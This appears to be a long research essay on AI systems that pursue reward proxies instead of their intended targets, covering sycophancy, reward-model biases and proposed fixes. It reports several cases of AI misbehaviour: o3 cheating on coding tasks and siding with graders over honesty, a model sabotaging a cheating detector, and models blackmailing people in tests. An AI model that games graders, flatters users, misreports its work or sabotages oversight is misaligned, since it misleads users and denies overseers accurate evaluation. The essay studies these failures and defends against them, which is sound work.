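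Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed most of each passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the text. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

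The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a model of badly informed raters. The experiment shows what happens when the reward contains almost no information about truth, so persuasiveness is the dominant source of reward, but it is weak evidence about training in which raters can check the answers.

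### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a second, more specific account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It adds that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

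On this account, the thumbs-up data were a minor source that gained influence when a stronger source weakened. That is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and gives no figures for the effect of each change. OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the tendency may not have been new.

The tests before release were partly subject to the same error they were meant to detect. OpenAI had a small group of users try the update and judged it partly by their thumbs-up ratings and preferences, which were favourable. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and gave more weight to the users' approval.

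### How current models compare

Fein and colleagues also tested their five reward models for sycophancy. They used only questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred that answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. The model that topped a leading benchmark did so 31 per cent of the time.

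Three of the five reward models were trained by the same process but started from different language models, and their rates were 24, 31 and 43 per cent. The ratings can't explain that variation, so the starting models must matter too. All five also undervalued caution, and adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent.

Finished chatbots vary even more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The chatbots included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which now have newer successors. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, with some Claude models near the bottom. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, but by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.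 The models' training stayed the same, so these increases show how much the measured rate depends on context. The comparison can't show how much of any model's rate comes from human ratings.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In another experiment, the same researchers trained a small model with an AI judge that followed written marking criteria. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Some of the resulting criteria openly rewarded sycophancy. For example, one favored answers that avoided correcting the user even on matters of fact.

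Criteria that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 37.9 per cent for neutral criteria and 36.9 per cent for criteria that emphasised their opposites. The judge's bias therefore added only about two points to a rate that was already high. When the researchers chose values at random, the effects went in both directions.

### Which errors can developers correct?

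Some corrections act on the reward model. Fein and colleagues measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between long and short correct answers, then removed that component from all its later judgements. In the older reward model, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. The five models' general accuracy fell only slightly, from an average of 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, so length bias had done little harm on this task. Similar corrections reduced the bias against uncertain answers.

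Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

ln(m₁/m₀)/β,

or zero if m₁ is no greater than m₀. In the example where agreeing answers scored 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5. They didn't test this formula, but cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief, and strong optimisation could exploit the detector's own mistakes.

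A simpler correction is to ask for the truth. Sharma and colleagues put a short exchange before each conversation they showed to Claude 2's reward model, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then chose less sycophantic answers. The researchers also compared the unmodified reward model with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, having each choose from 4,096 answers by a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time. The ideal judge did so about 25 per cent of the time, because sometimes there was no truthful answer to choose.

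The method that worked for length failed for sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues removed the component associated with agreement, the reward models could become less likely to agree with users who were wrong, but only with a drawback such as agreeing less often with users who were right. The test used questions on which the reward models had ranked the correct answer first when the user made no suggestion. The models therefore had information about which answer was correct, but the user's opinion could outweigh it.

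## Has a system that pursues a proxy changed its target or mistaken it?

In Evans's village, the older people call the hermit "Turnip" by mistake, while the younger ones do so because it has become his name. A visitor would hear the same sentences from both groups and could not tell from them who was mistaken. Researchers who watch an AI system pursue a proxy have the same problem, because its misbehaviour could come from a mistake about the target or from a different objective.

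### Four readings of one misbehaviour

Suppose developers want an assistant that writes working programs, and they reward it whenever a program passes a set of tests. Late in training, the assistant edits the tests so that a broken program passes. There are at least four ways to read this:

1. The assistant's objective never concerned working programs. It was always about passing tests.
2. The objective did concern working programs, but it shifted to passing tests during training.
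3. The objective still concerns working programs, but the assistant falsely believes that a program works if it passes the edited tests.
4. Nothing about the assistant settles which of the two its objective concerns.

Researchers can test whether the assistant has changed its target or mistaken it, because the two readings predict different results. They can tell the assistant the facts, make it choose between the target and the proxy, or give the same choice to earlier checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

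| Reading | Assistant learns that edited tests prove nothing | It must choose between a working program and a pass | Earlier checkpoints face the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never concerned the target | Keeps editing | Chooses the pass | Choose the pass, if they choose consistently at all |
| Shifted | Keeps editing | Chooses the pass | Choose the working program |
| Mistaken | Stops editing | Chooses the working program once it can tell the two apart | Choose the working program once they can tell the two apart |
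| No determinate answer | Response depends on irrelevant details | Choice depends on irrelevant details | No settled pattern |

The first two readings differ only in the last column. An early checkpoint's good training scores can't show which reading is right, because working programs and passes coincided in training. Researchers also have to test the early checkpoint on cases where a program works without passing or passes without working.

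The third reading is hard to refute because its defender can always attribute another false belief to the assistant. If the assistant keeps editing tests after learning that edited tests prove nothing, the defender can say it thinks this user only wants to see the tests pass. The reading becomes less credible with each added belief, especially if those beliefs affect nothing else the assistant does.

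The fourth reading requires the finished agent itself to have no definite goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes training environments in which two goals lead to the same behaviour, though they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Training in such an environment doesn't determine which goal an agent will acquire, but each finished agent may still have a definite one, so this kind of training isn't enough to establish the fourth reading.

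### Would the system correct itself?

Evans's test was to tell a name's users the facts and see whether they took back what they had said. The equivalent for the assistant is to tell it the facts and see whether it stops editing the tests. Asking its opinion is easier but much less informative.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes asking OpenAI's o3 to write a fast piece of code. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring program had already stored. When METR asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 said no 10 times out of 10. On another task, METR added instructions, such as not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt said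 that the work would help scientists and have real consequences.

The model o3 passed Evans's test verbally but didn't change its behavior. The third reading is therefore implausible for these tasks. It may be right for some others, because METR also found tasks on which o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

A system's answer may not reveal its objective, for several reasons. Developers often train conversation and coding with different rewards, so a model can learn to disapprove of cheating in conversation and to cheat when coding. A question asked afterwards also starts new reasoning, which may not resemble whatever produced the cheating. Sharma and colleagues found assistants that apologise for correct answers when a user doubts them, and such assistants might also confess to objectives they don't have. Finally, the answer may be another attempt to score well. In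 one transcript from a 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, a model wrote that it should put users before graders because graders would reward that.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers can avoid the problem of verbal answers by studying agents that don't talk. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still avoided obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

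The reward in the CoinRun experiment was correct, unlike a rating that favours length or flattery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the faulty-reward case goal misspecification and the CoinRun case goal misgeneralisation. Misbehaviour earns a high reward in the first case, but a low one in the second as soon as pursuing the proxy no longer achieves the target.

The number of coins an agent collects can be misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) found that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but the baseline for an agent that ignores coins was 55.50 per cent, because it often runs into one on its way. Getting stuck or dying less often could explain the small difference.

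The third reading, that the agent was mistaken about where the coin was, has little support here. The coin was visible on the screen, and the agent went past it. Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A system that was pursuing the coin but was mistaken about its location should have responded to the sight of it.

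The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic's proxy was being at the wall, and the agent's was moving right. If a learned objective is what a system in fact pursues, this system's objective was moving right, because only the part that chooses actions determines what the agent does, and that part behaved consistently. On that definition, the critic's different target does not support the fourth reading.

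That leaves the first two readings. The main tests used fully trained agents, so they can't rule out an early phase in which the agent went for the coin. But nothing in the training would have favoured such a phase over running right, and the first reading is simpler. A small change to the training was enough to produce a different objective. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere.

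A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that the designers' target can be indefinite even if the agent's target is definite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this was the wrong choice depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, which they didn't have to decide when they trained the agent on yellow lines.

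### Following an objective through training

To test the second reading, researchers need to know what a system pursued at different stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents had a single goal, such as a red cross. The other 96 first learned one goal and then trained on a second for another 3 million steps. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each.

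The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that they had never had to choose between most of these objects in training. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90 per cent of new pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This consistency counts against the fourth reading as a general account of such agents.

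Agents also continued to favour features of the first goal after the second stage, even features that no longer earned any reward. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being crosses, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second goal's other feature much less. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences. The researchers changed the goal deliberately, so this isn't an unintended shift, but it shows that rewards can still affect an agent's objective after they stop.

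Checkpoints are less useful if they are too far apart, because an objective could appear and disappear between them. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found that agents in a small grid world improved in sudden steps, from simple behaviour that earned little reward to more complex behaviour that earned more.

In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) used many checkpoints to find out what a reward model was encouraging. Their method gives a language model sets of answers from successive checkpoints and asks it to describe what is changing. The method keeps the descriptions that best account for the rewards, then repeats the process on the answers they explain worst. In one case, a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness also encouraged a chatbot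 to discuss illegal or unethical acts more freely. The method found such a misaligned objective in 59 per cent of 34 runs. In a smaller comparison, it did so in three of four runs with all the checkpoints, but in only one of four with just the first and last.

However, this method isn't well suited to finding shifts. It discards any objective whose strength doesn't follow a smooth trend, such as steady growth or growth that levels off. If a chatbot first became more accurate and later gave up accuracy for confidence, the method might discard accuracy as an objective because it rose and then fell. The method also describes what the reward encourages, which may differ from what the model has come to pursue, as it did in CoinRun.

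### Models that track the grader

One possible proxy is the grader, meaning whatever scores the system's outputs. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a model this kind of objective. They trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which it knew about only from the documents.

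An objective of pleasing reward models, together with beliefs about what they like, would explain this, but forty-seven separate habits wouldn't. When the model got new information about reward models, it moved further from what users wanted, so it doesn't fit the third reading. The researchers also trained it to conceal its objective, which is another reason to distrust verbal answers, but three of four teams of auditors uncovered the objective. Because the researchers gave the model this objective themselves, the study can't show how often ordinary training produces one.

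*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the Apollo Research and OpenAI study, looked for such an objective in a real system. It used four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The method resembles Evans's test, except that the researchers changed what the model believed and watched what it did.

Changing one belief at a time didn't work. A model that learns that the grader likes for-loops may conclude that users like them too, and write for-loops to please the users. The researchers therefore put the two in conflict. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers some feature and the users prefer its opposite, and another copy on documents that reverse the preferences. If p₁ is how often the first copy produces the feature and p₂ how often the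 second does, the measure is

gap = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues first tested conflicts over trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The late model had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to anyone the documents mentioned.

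The next test used a more important conflict, between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
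|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the same formula to these rates. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treated a broken promise as a failure, worked out that the grader would give an honest admission a failing grade, and broke the promise. It had no false belief about what its developers wanted, so the third reading does not fit this case.

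The second reading fits better, but the early checkpoint already leaned towards the grader. The importance of the grader relative to the developers changed, and there may have been no single point at which one replaced the other. The late model was also more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary honesty test could therefore have made the late checkpoint look like an improvement if the model believed it was being graded for honesty.

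These results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. They also depend on implanted beliefs working like real ones. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do, because it implanted a belief that passed behavioural tests but didn't have the expected effect on later training.

### Learning to cheat

The experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* followed a study published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training where such cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests that had nothing to do with passing coding tasks. When asked to help build a tool for detecting cheating, for example, it tried to weaken the tool 12 per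 cent of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

If the model had merely been mistaken about what counted as solving a coding task, it would have had no reason to sabotage the detector, so something other than its beliefs about the tasks had probably changed. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A model that has permission to cheat can do so and still be doing what its developers want. Two models can therefore earn the same rewards for the same actions and end up with different objectives.

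*Shallow Beliefs* reproduced both results with a simpler, public set of tasks. It also found that implanting a belief through documents did not give the same protection as giving an instruction.

A third study at first seems to show a system mistaking its target. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests, but only when they were written as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. The models that had learned the constitution started lower and reached 60 per cent after 60 steps, but had almost caught up after 120.

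By then, 92 per cent of these models' harmful answers came after an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 per cent for the original model. These excuses were more likely a product of the change than its cause, since they appeared as training rewarded the harmful answers. Taken at face value, they would fit the third reading, in which the models accept the rule but misjudge what it covers. But the models didn't go back to refusing when they were shown the constitution or when their reasoning was started with a reminder of it.

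Reminding a model of a rule doesn't tell it that the rule covers shivs, so a better test would be to tell it that directly. If the model then gave another excuse, very little evidence would remain for the third reading. Even so, any shift was only partial, because the original model still almost never gave harmful answers to plainly worded requests, which the training had penalised.

### Is reward itself the target?

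This leaves open whether a system could come to pursue reward for its own sake. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that this is unlikely. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

In Turner's example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, and that processing was about rubbish. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about buttons. It might avoid the button, since pressing it could turn the robot into something that no longer tidies up. Turner argues that although training selects agents for getting reward, it selects equally for everything that always goes with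 reward, such as getting rubbish into the bin. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about other things.

Ngo and colleagues think systems may come to pursue the feedback process. They expect that the more consistently a goal correlates with reward, the more likely a system is to learn it. They add that a system could come to pursue the feedback process even if raters made no errors, because controlling the feedback would earn a high reward whatever the designers chose to reward.

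The two sides disagree mainly about what accompanies reward most consistently. For a robot that only tidies, putting rubbish in the bin accompanies reward as consistently as anything else. If a system also writes code, proves theorems and answers letters, each task has its own measure of success, and the grader's approval may be the only thing the tasks have in common. Turner concedes that a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, and also concedes not having analysed systems that start as language models. That gap matters because a language model has read about reward and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, whereas the robot doesn't know about reward early in training and so doesn't think about it. The choice of algorithm may also matter. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer gwern thinks a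 broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target.

The CoinRun result supports Turner's view, because the agent learned to move right and kept doing so once the coin was moved, even though it lost reward. The o3 results support Ngo and colleagues, because the late model's behaviour depended heavily on its prediction of what the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues also report Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Fable 5 must therefore have been using that representation.

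This is still less than Turner's definition requires. A model that cheats on tests may be trying to finish the task as the tests define it. In a clearer case, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, while other text in the prompt showed that a grader would reward even ones. The model ignored the user and followed the grader's preference. But the researchers chose this transcript for its clarity. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in about 40 per cent of transcripts, which is often but not "reliably", as Turner's definition requires.

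These experiments also don't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Their method could perhaps separate the two if one copy of a model learned that graders' scores still affect its training, and another learned that graders still give scores but nobody uses them. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would keep pleasing the grader in both cases, while one that wanted to avoid being changed would have no reason to do so in the second.

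## Would a sortal constraint keep a learned objective on its target?

A name that must refer to a person can't come to refer to a bear. An equivalent rule for an AI system would restrict the kind of thing its objective can be about. For example, the rule might allow states of the world as targets but exclude ratings, sensor readings and the record of the system's own rewards. Under this rule, a cleaning robot could aim at a clean floor, but not at a camera image of a clean floor or a high score for cleaning.

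A rating is itself a state of the world, such as a number in a computer's memory. It differs from a clean floor only in that people use it to find out about something else. The rule therefore has to exclude whatever the designers use to measure success, and the designers have to know what those things are.

A sortal constraint on a name could block a shift in reference, allow it, make it happen sooner or leave the name without a referent. Training always produces some behaviour, so a trained system can't be left without an objective in the same way. If the constraint rules out the objective that training would otherwise favour, the system will probably acquire the next most favoured objective of the right kind.

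### Shifts between kinds and within a kind

Some shifts keep an objective within the same kind of thing, while others move it to a different kind, as when a system stops pursuing success at a task and starts pursuing a high number in the reward record.

| Intended target | What the system pursues instead | Does "states of the world only" block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | A high number in the reward record | Yes |
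| Working programs | A "pass" from the tests | Yes |
| Diamonds in a goal area | Camera images of diamonds | Yes |
| True answers | Answers that convince readers | No |
| The coin | Moving right | No |
| Helpful answers | Long answers | No |

Suppose the designers want a target T, but training without a constraint would lead to a proxy P, so they require the objective to concern something of kind K.

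1. T must belong to K, or the constraint would exclude the designers' own target.
2. If they enforce the constraint, the system's objective concerns something in K.
3. If P is not in K, the system can't end up pursuing P, so the constraint blocks the shift.
4. If P is in K, then T and P both satisfy the constraint, which gives the system no reason to favour T.
5. Whatever favoured P before, such as a rater error, still favours it, so the shift goes ahead.

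Blocking one shift doesn't guarantee that the system ends up with T. Suppose a system that answers questions could learn to raise its recorded score, to convince its raters or to tell the truth, and that in training these earn a reward 100, 95 and 80 per cent of the time respectively. If the constraint excludes raising the recorded score, convincing the raters still fits the rewards better than telling the truth.

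The designers could choose a narrower kind. If only an answer's accuracy counts, convincing falsehoods no longer qualify, but a system could then reply to every question with a true but useless remark. Excluding useless remarks takes another restriction. Each restriction adds to a description of the target, and the designers used ratings because they couldn't write that description down.

Behaviour alone doesn't always show which group a shift belongs to. When the robot hand only seemed to grasp the ball, its objective might have been about the camera image, which the constraint excludes, or the position of the claw, which it allows. If a system has merely misidentified its target, its objective hasn't shifted, so the constraint has nothing to block.

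### Objectives over a model of the world

The most direct way to impose the constraint is to write it into the objective's definition. Hibbard (2011) proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions*, in response to a problem that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described. They imagined an agent with a "delusion box" that lets it change its observations before it receives them. If the agent's utility depends only on its observations, it will use the box to show itself whatever scores highest.

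Hibbard's agent instead learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the states of the model. If h is the agent's history, q the model it has learned and z a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over all z. The agent weights the value of each way the world might be by how probable its evidence makes it.

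One of Hibbard's two examples shows why such an agent would not use the box. A variable in the environment is set to true or false at random every four steps. The agent earns 1 whenever its latest guess matches the variable, regardless of what it observes. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5.

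Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for agents in general. The advantage of honest observation also disappears in a fully predictable environment, because an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. In practice, designers also have to describe the target before they know what the agent's model will contain. They might write "John Smith is healthy", and an algorithm would then have to find the parts of the model that represent John Smith and his health, but it may find no match.

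A world model can also represent the agent's own sensors and rewards. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some utility functions therefore assign high utility to self-delusion. If the function assigns the highest value to states in which the reward signal is 1, an agent that fixes the signal at 1 achieves what its objective specifies. Computing utility from a world model imposes the sortal constraint only if the function ignores the parts of the model that represent sensors and rewards.

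In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) test the idea on a small grid where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time. It can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens, by visiting a certain square. A reward function that counts the diamonds in the latest observation gives the most reward if the agent covers its whole view with fakes and then walks to the goal area.

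If the reward function instead takes the agent's beliefs as its input, the fakes earn no reward. The agent knows it put them there, so it doesn't believe the goal area contains more diamonds. The constraint has blocked a shift from diamonds to images of diamonds.

This result holds only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. If the function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can gain reward by entering them. An agent that plans for the possibility that its world model will change may also have a reason to protect the model from changes, including corrections by its designers. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no such reason if it plans as though it will always use its current model, provided that its reward function is fixed and its model affects the world only through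 its actions.

Now suppose a question-answering system has the same design. Its designers fit the reward function to readers' ratings, so the function rewards the system whenever it believes that a reader will accept an answer as true. The system gains nothing by editing the ratings. But a reader's acceptance is a state of the world, and the system can produce it with invented evidence, as happened when training made wrong answers more convincing. The system's beliefs are accurate and the constraint is satisfied, yet its objective is still readers' acceptance rather than truth. Everitt and colleagues likewise separate tampering from exploiting a badly specified reward, and they leave open how to specify a good one.

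Developers of today's chatbots don't write objectives of this sort, because a large language model has no separate world model with labeled parts. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a forum post, discusses a proposal to find the concept of the target inside a trained system and connect the system's planning to it. One difficulty is that systems learn concepts only as precisely as their training requires. A vague concept of honesty might work well at first but could develop in several directions as the system learned more. The resulting concepts might all be about states of the world, in which case a sortal constraint wouldn't rule any of them out.

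### Reward models that ignore the wrong features

A second approach tries to block some shifts within a kind by training the reward model to ignore particular features. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from an ideal called counterfactual invariance. If Z is a feature that shouldn't matter, such as length, the reward for an answer should stay the same whatever value Z takes:

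r(answer with Z = z) = r(answer with Z = z′).

Testing this directly would require two versions of each answer that differ only in Z, which are hard to produce. Wang and colleagues therefore require only that rewards be statistically independent of Z, a weaker condition. They sort answers into groups, for example by length, and add a training penalty whenever the distribution of rewards differs between groups.

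They tested the method on sycophancy by planting a bias in the data. In each question, the user tentatively suggested an answer. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred reply 80 per cent of the time and the rejected reply 20 per cent of the time. The researchers trained chatbots with different reward models and sampled 50 replies to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase on 92.67 per cent of questions. This fell to 62.64 per cent with the penalty, and to 19.78 per cent when they applied the penalty separately to preferred and rejected replies.

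That is a large effect, but the answers users suggested were always correct. The experiment shows that the method can stop a chatbot from relying on a phrase, not that it makes the chatbot more willing to correct a user who is wrong.

Making a score independent of a feature also differs from making it ignore that feature. Suppose careful writers produce longer and more accurate answers, so accuracy T and length B have a correlation of 0.6. A perfect reward model would score each answer by T alone, but longer answers would still score higher on average, and the penalty would treat this as bias. If both variables are normal with a variance of 1, removing the association completely gives a score of T − 0.6B. This score has a correlation of only 0.8 with accuracy, and it is lower for the longer of two equally accurate answers. Some newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had a similar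 bias against length.

Wang and colleagues' method had mixed results on review classification. On restaurant reviews, it reduced bias and greatly improved accuracy. On film reviews that mentioned the theme linked to the bias, the version that had worked best against sycophancy lowered accuracy from an average of about 74 per cent to 58 per cent, while the simpler version raised it to 88 per cent.

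The method also requires designers to name the feature in advance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid this by instead asking a language model to name the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

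Rewriting can change other features too. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. The researchers therefore take pairs of answers, attach them to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so differences in length or style shouldn't affect the reward.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 77.5 to 87.1 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 97.9 to 97.5 per cent. The new reward model also kept its advantage under moderate optimisation. When the old and new models each selected the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated the new model's selection better 45 per cent of the time, the old model's better 22 per cent of the time, and the rest as ties.

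Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the number of irrelevant features has little effect on how well the method recovers the true reward. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the causal attributes and that each rewrite changes exactly one of them. Both assumptions are doubtful for convincing falsehoods. If the language model fails to detect that a claim is false, its "more accurate" rewrite may only look more accurate. With a weaker language model, the gain over an ordinary reward model was 4.5 points instead of 6.6.

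*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a more recent method, which estimates how well an answer matches the intention behind the prompt by trying to predict the prompt from the answer. Adding this signal improved a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6 per cent. The signal should help against padding and flattery unrelated to the question. But a false answer, such as "the Danube flows into the Baltic", can fit a question about the Danube as well as the true answer does.

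Even a perfect version of these methods would depend on what its designers counted as quality. Wang and colleagues say their reward model learns "true" causal relationships, and explain in a footnote that "true" refers to what the user believes is true. By that standard, an answer that convinces the user of something false isn't an error the method should remove.

### Principles in words

A third approach is to explain the target to the system. Unlike a constraint on kinds, an explanation can distinguish true answers from convincing ones, because language has words for both. But a system that can state a principle may not act on it.

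*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of teaching good behaviour to older Anthropic models. Its tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its behaviour in terms of its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with datasets of equal size, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference.

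Training on advice to other people worked even better. In this dataset, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant helped them think it through, following Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Three million tokens of advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, while the original dilemmas took 85 million tokens to do the same. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the explanations mattered too. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution.

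In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that a model can apply a principle in situations unlike the examples used to teach it. Direct training on the dilemmas improved scores on similar dilemmas but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. However, the tests concerned blackmail, sabotage and framing, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model would stop pursuing a grader's approval.

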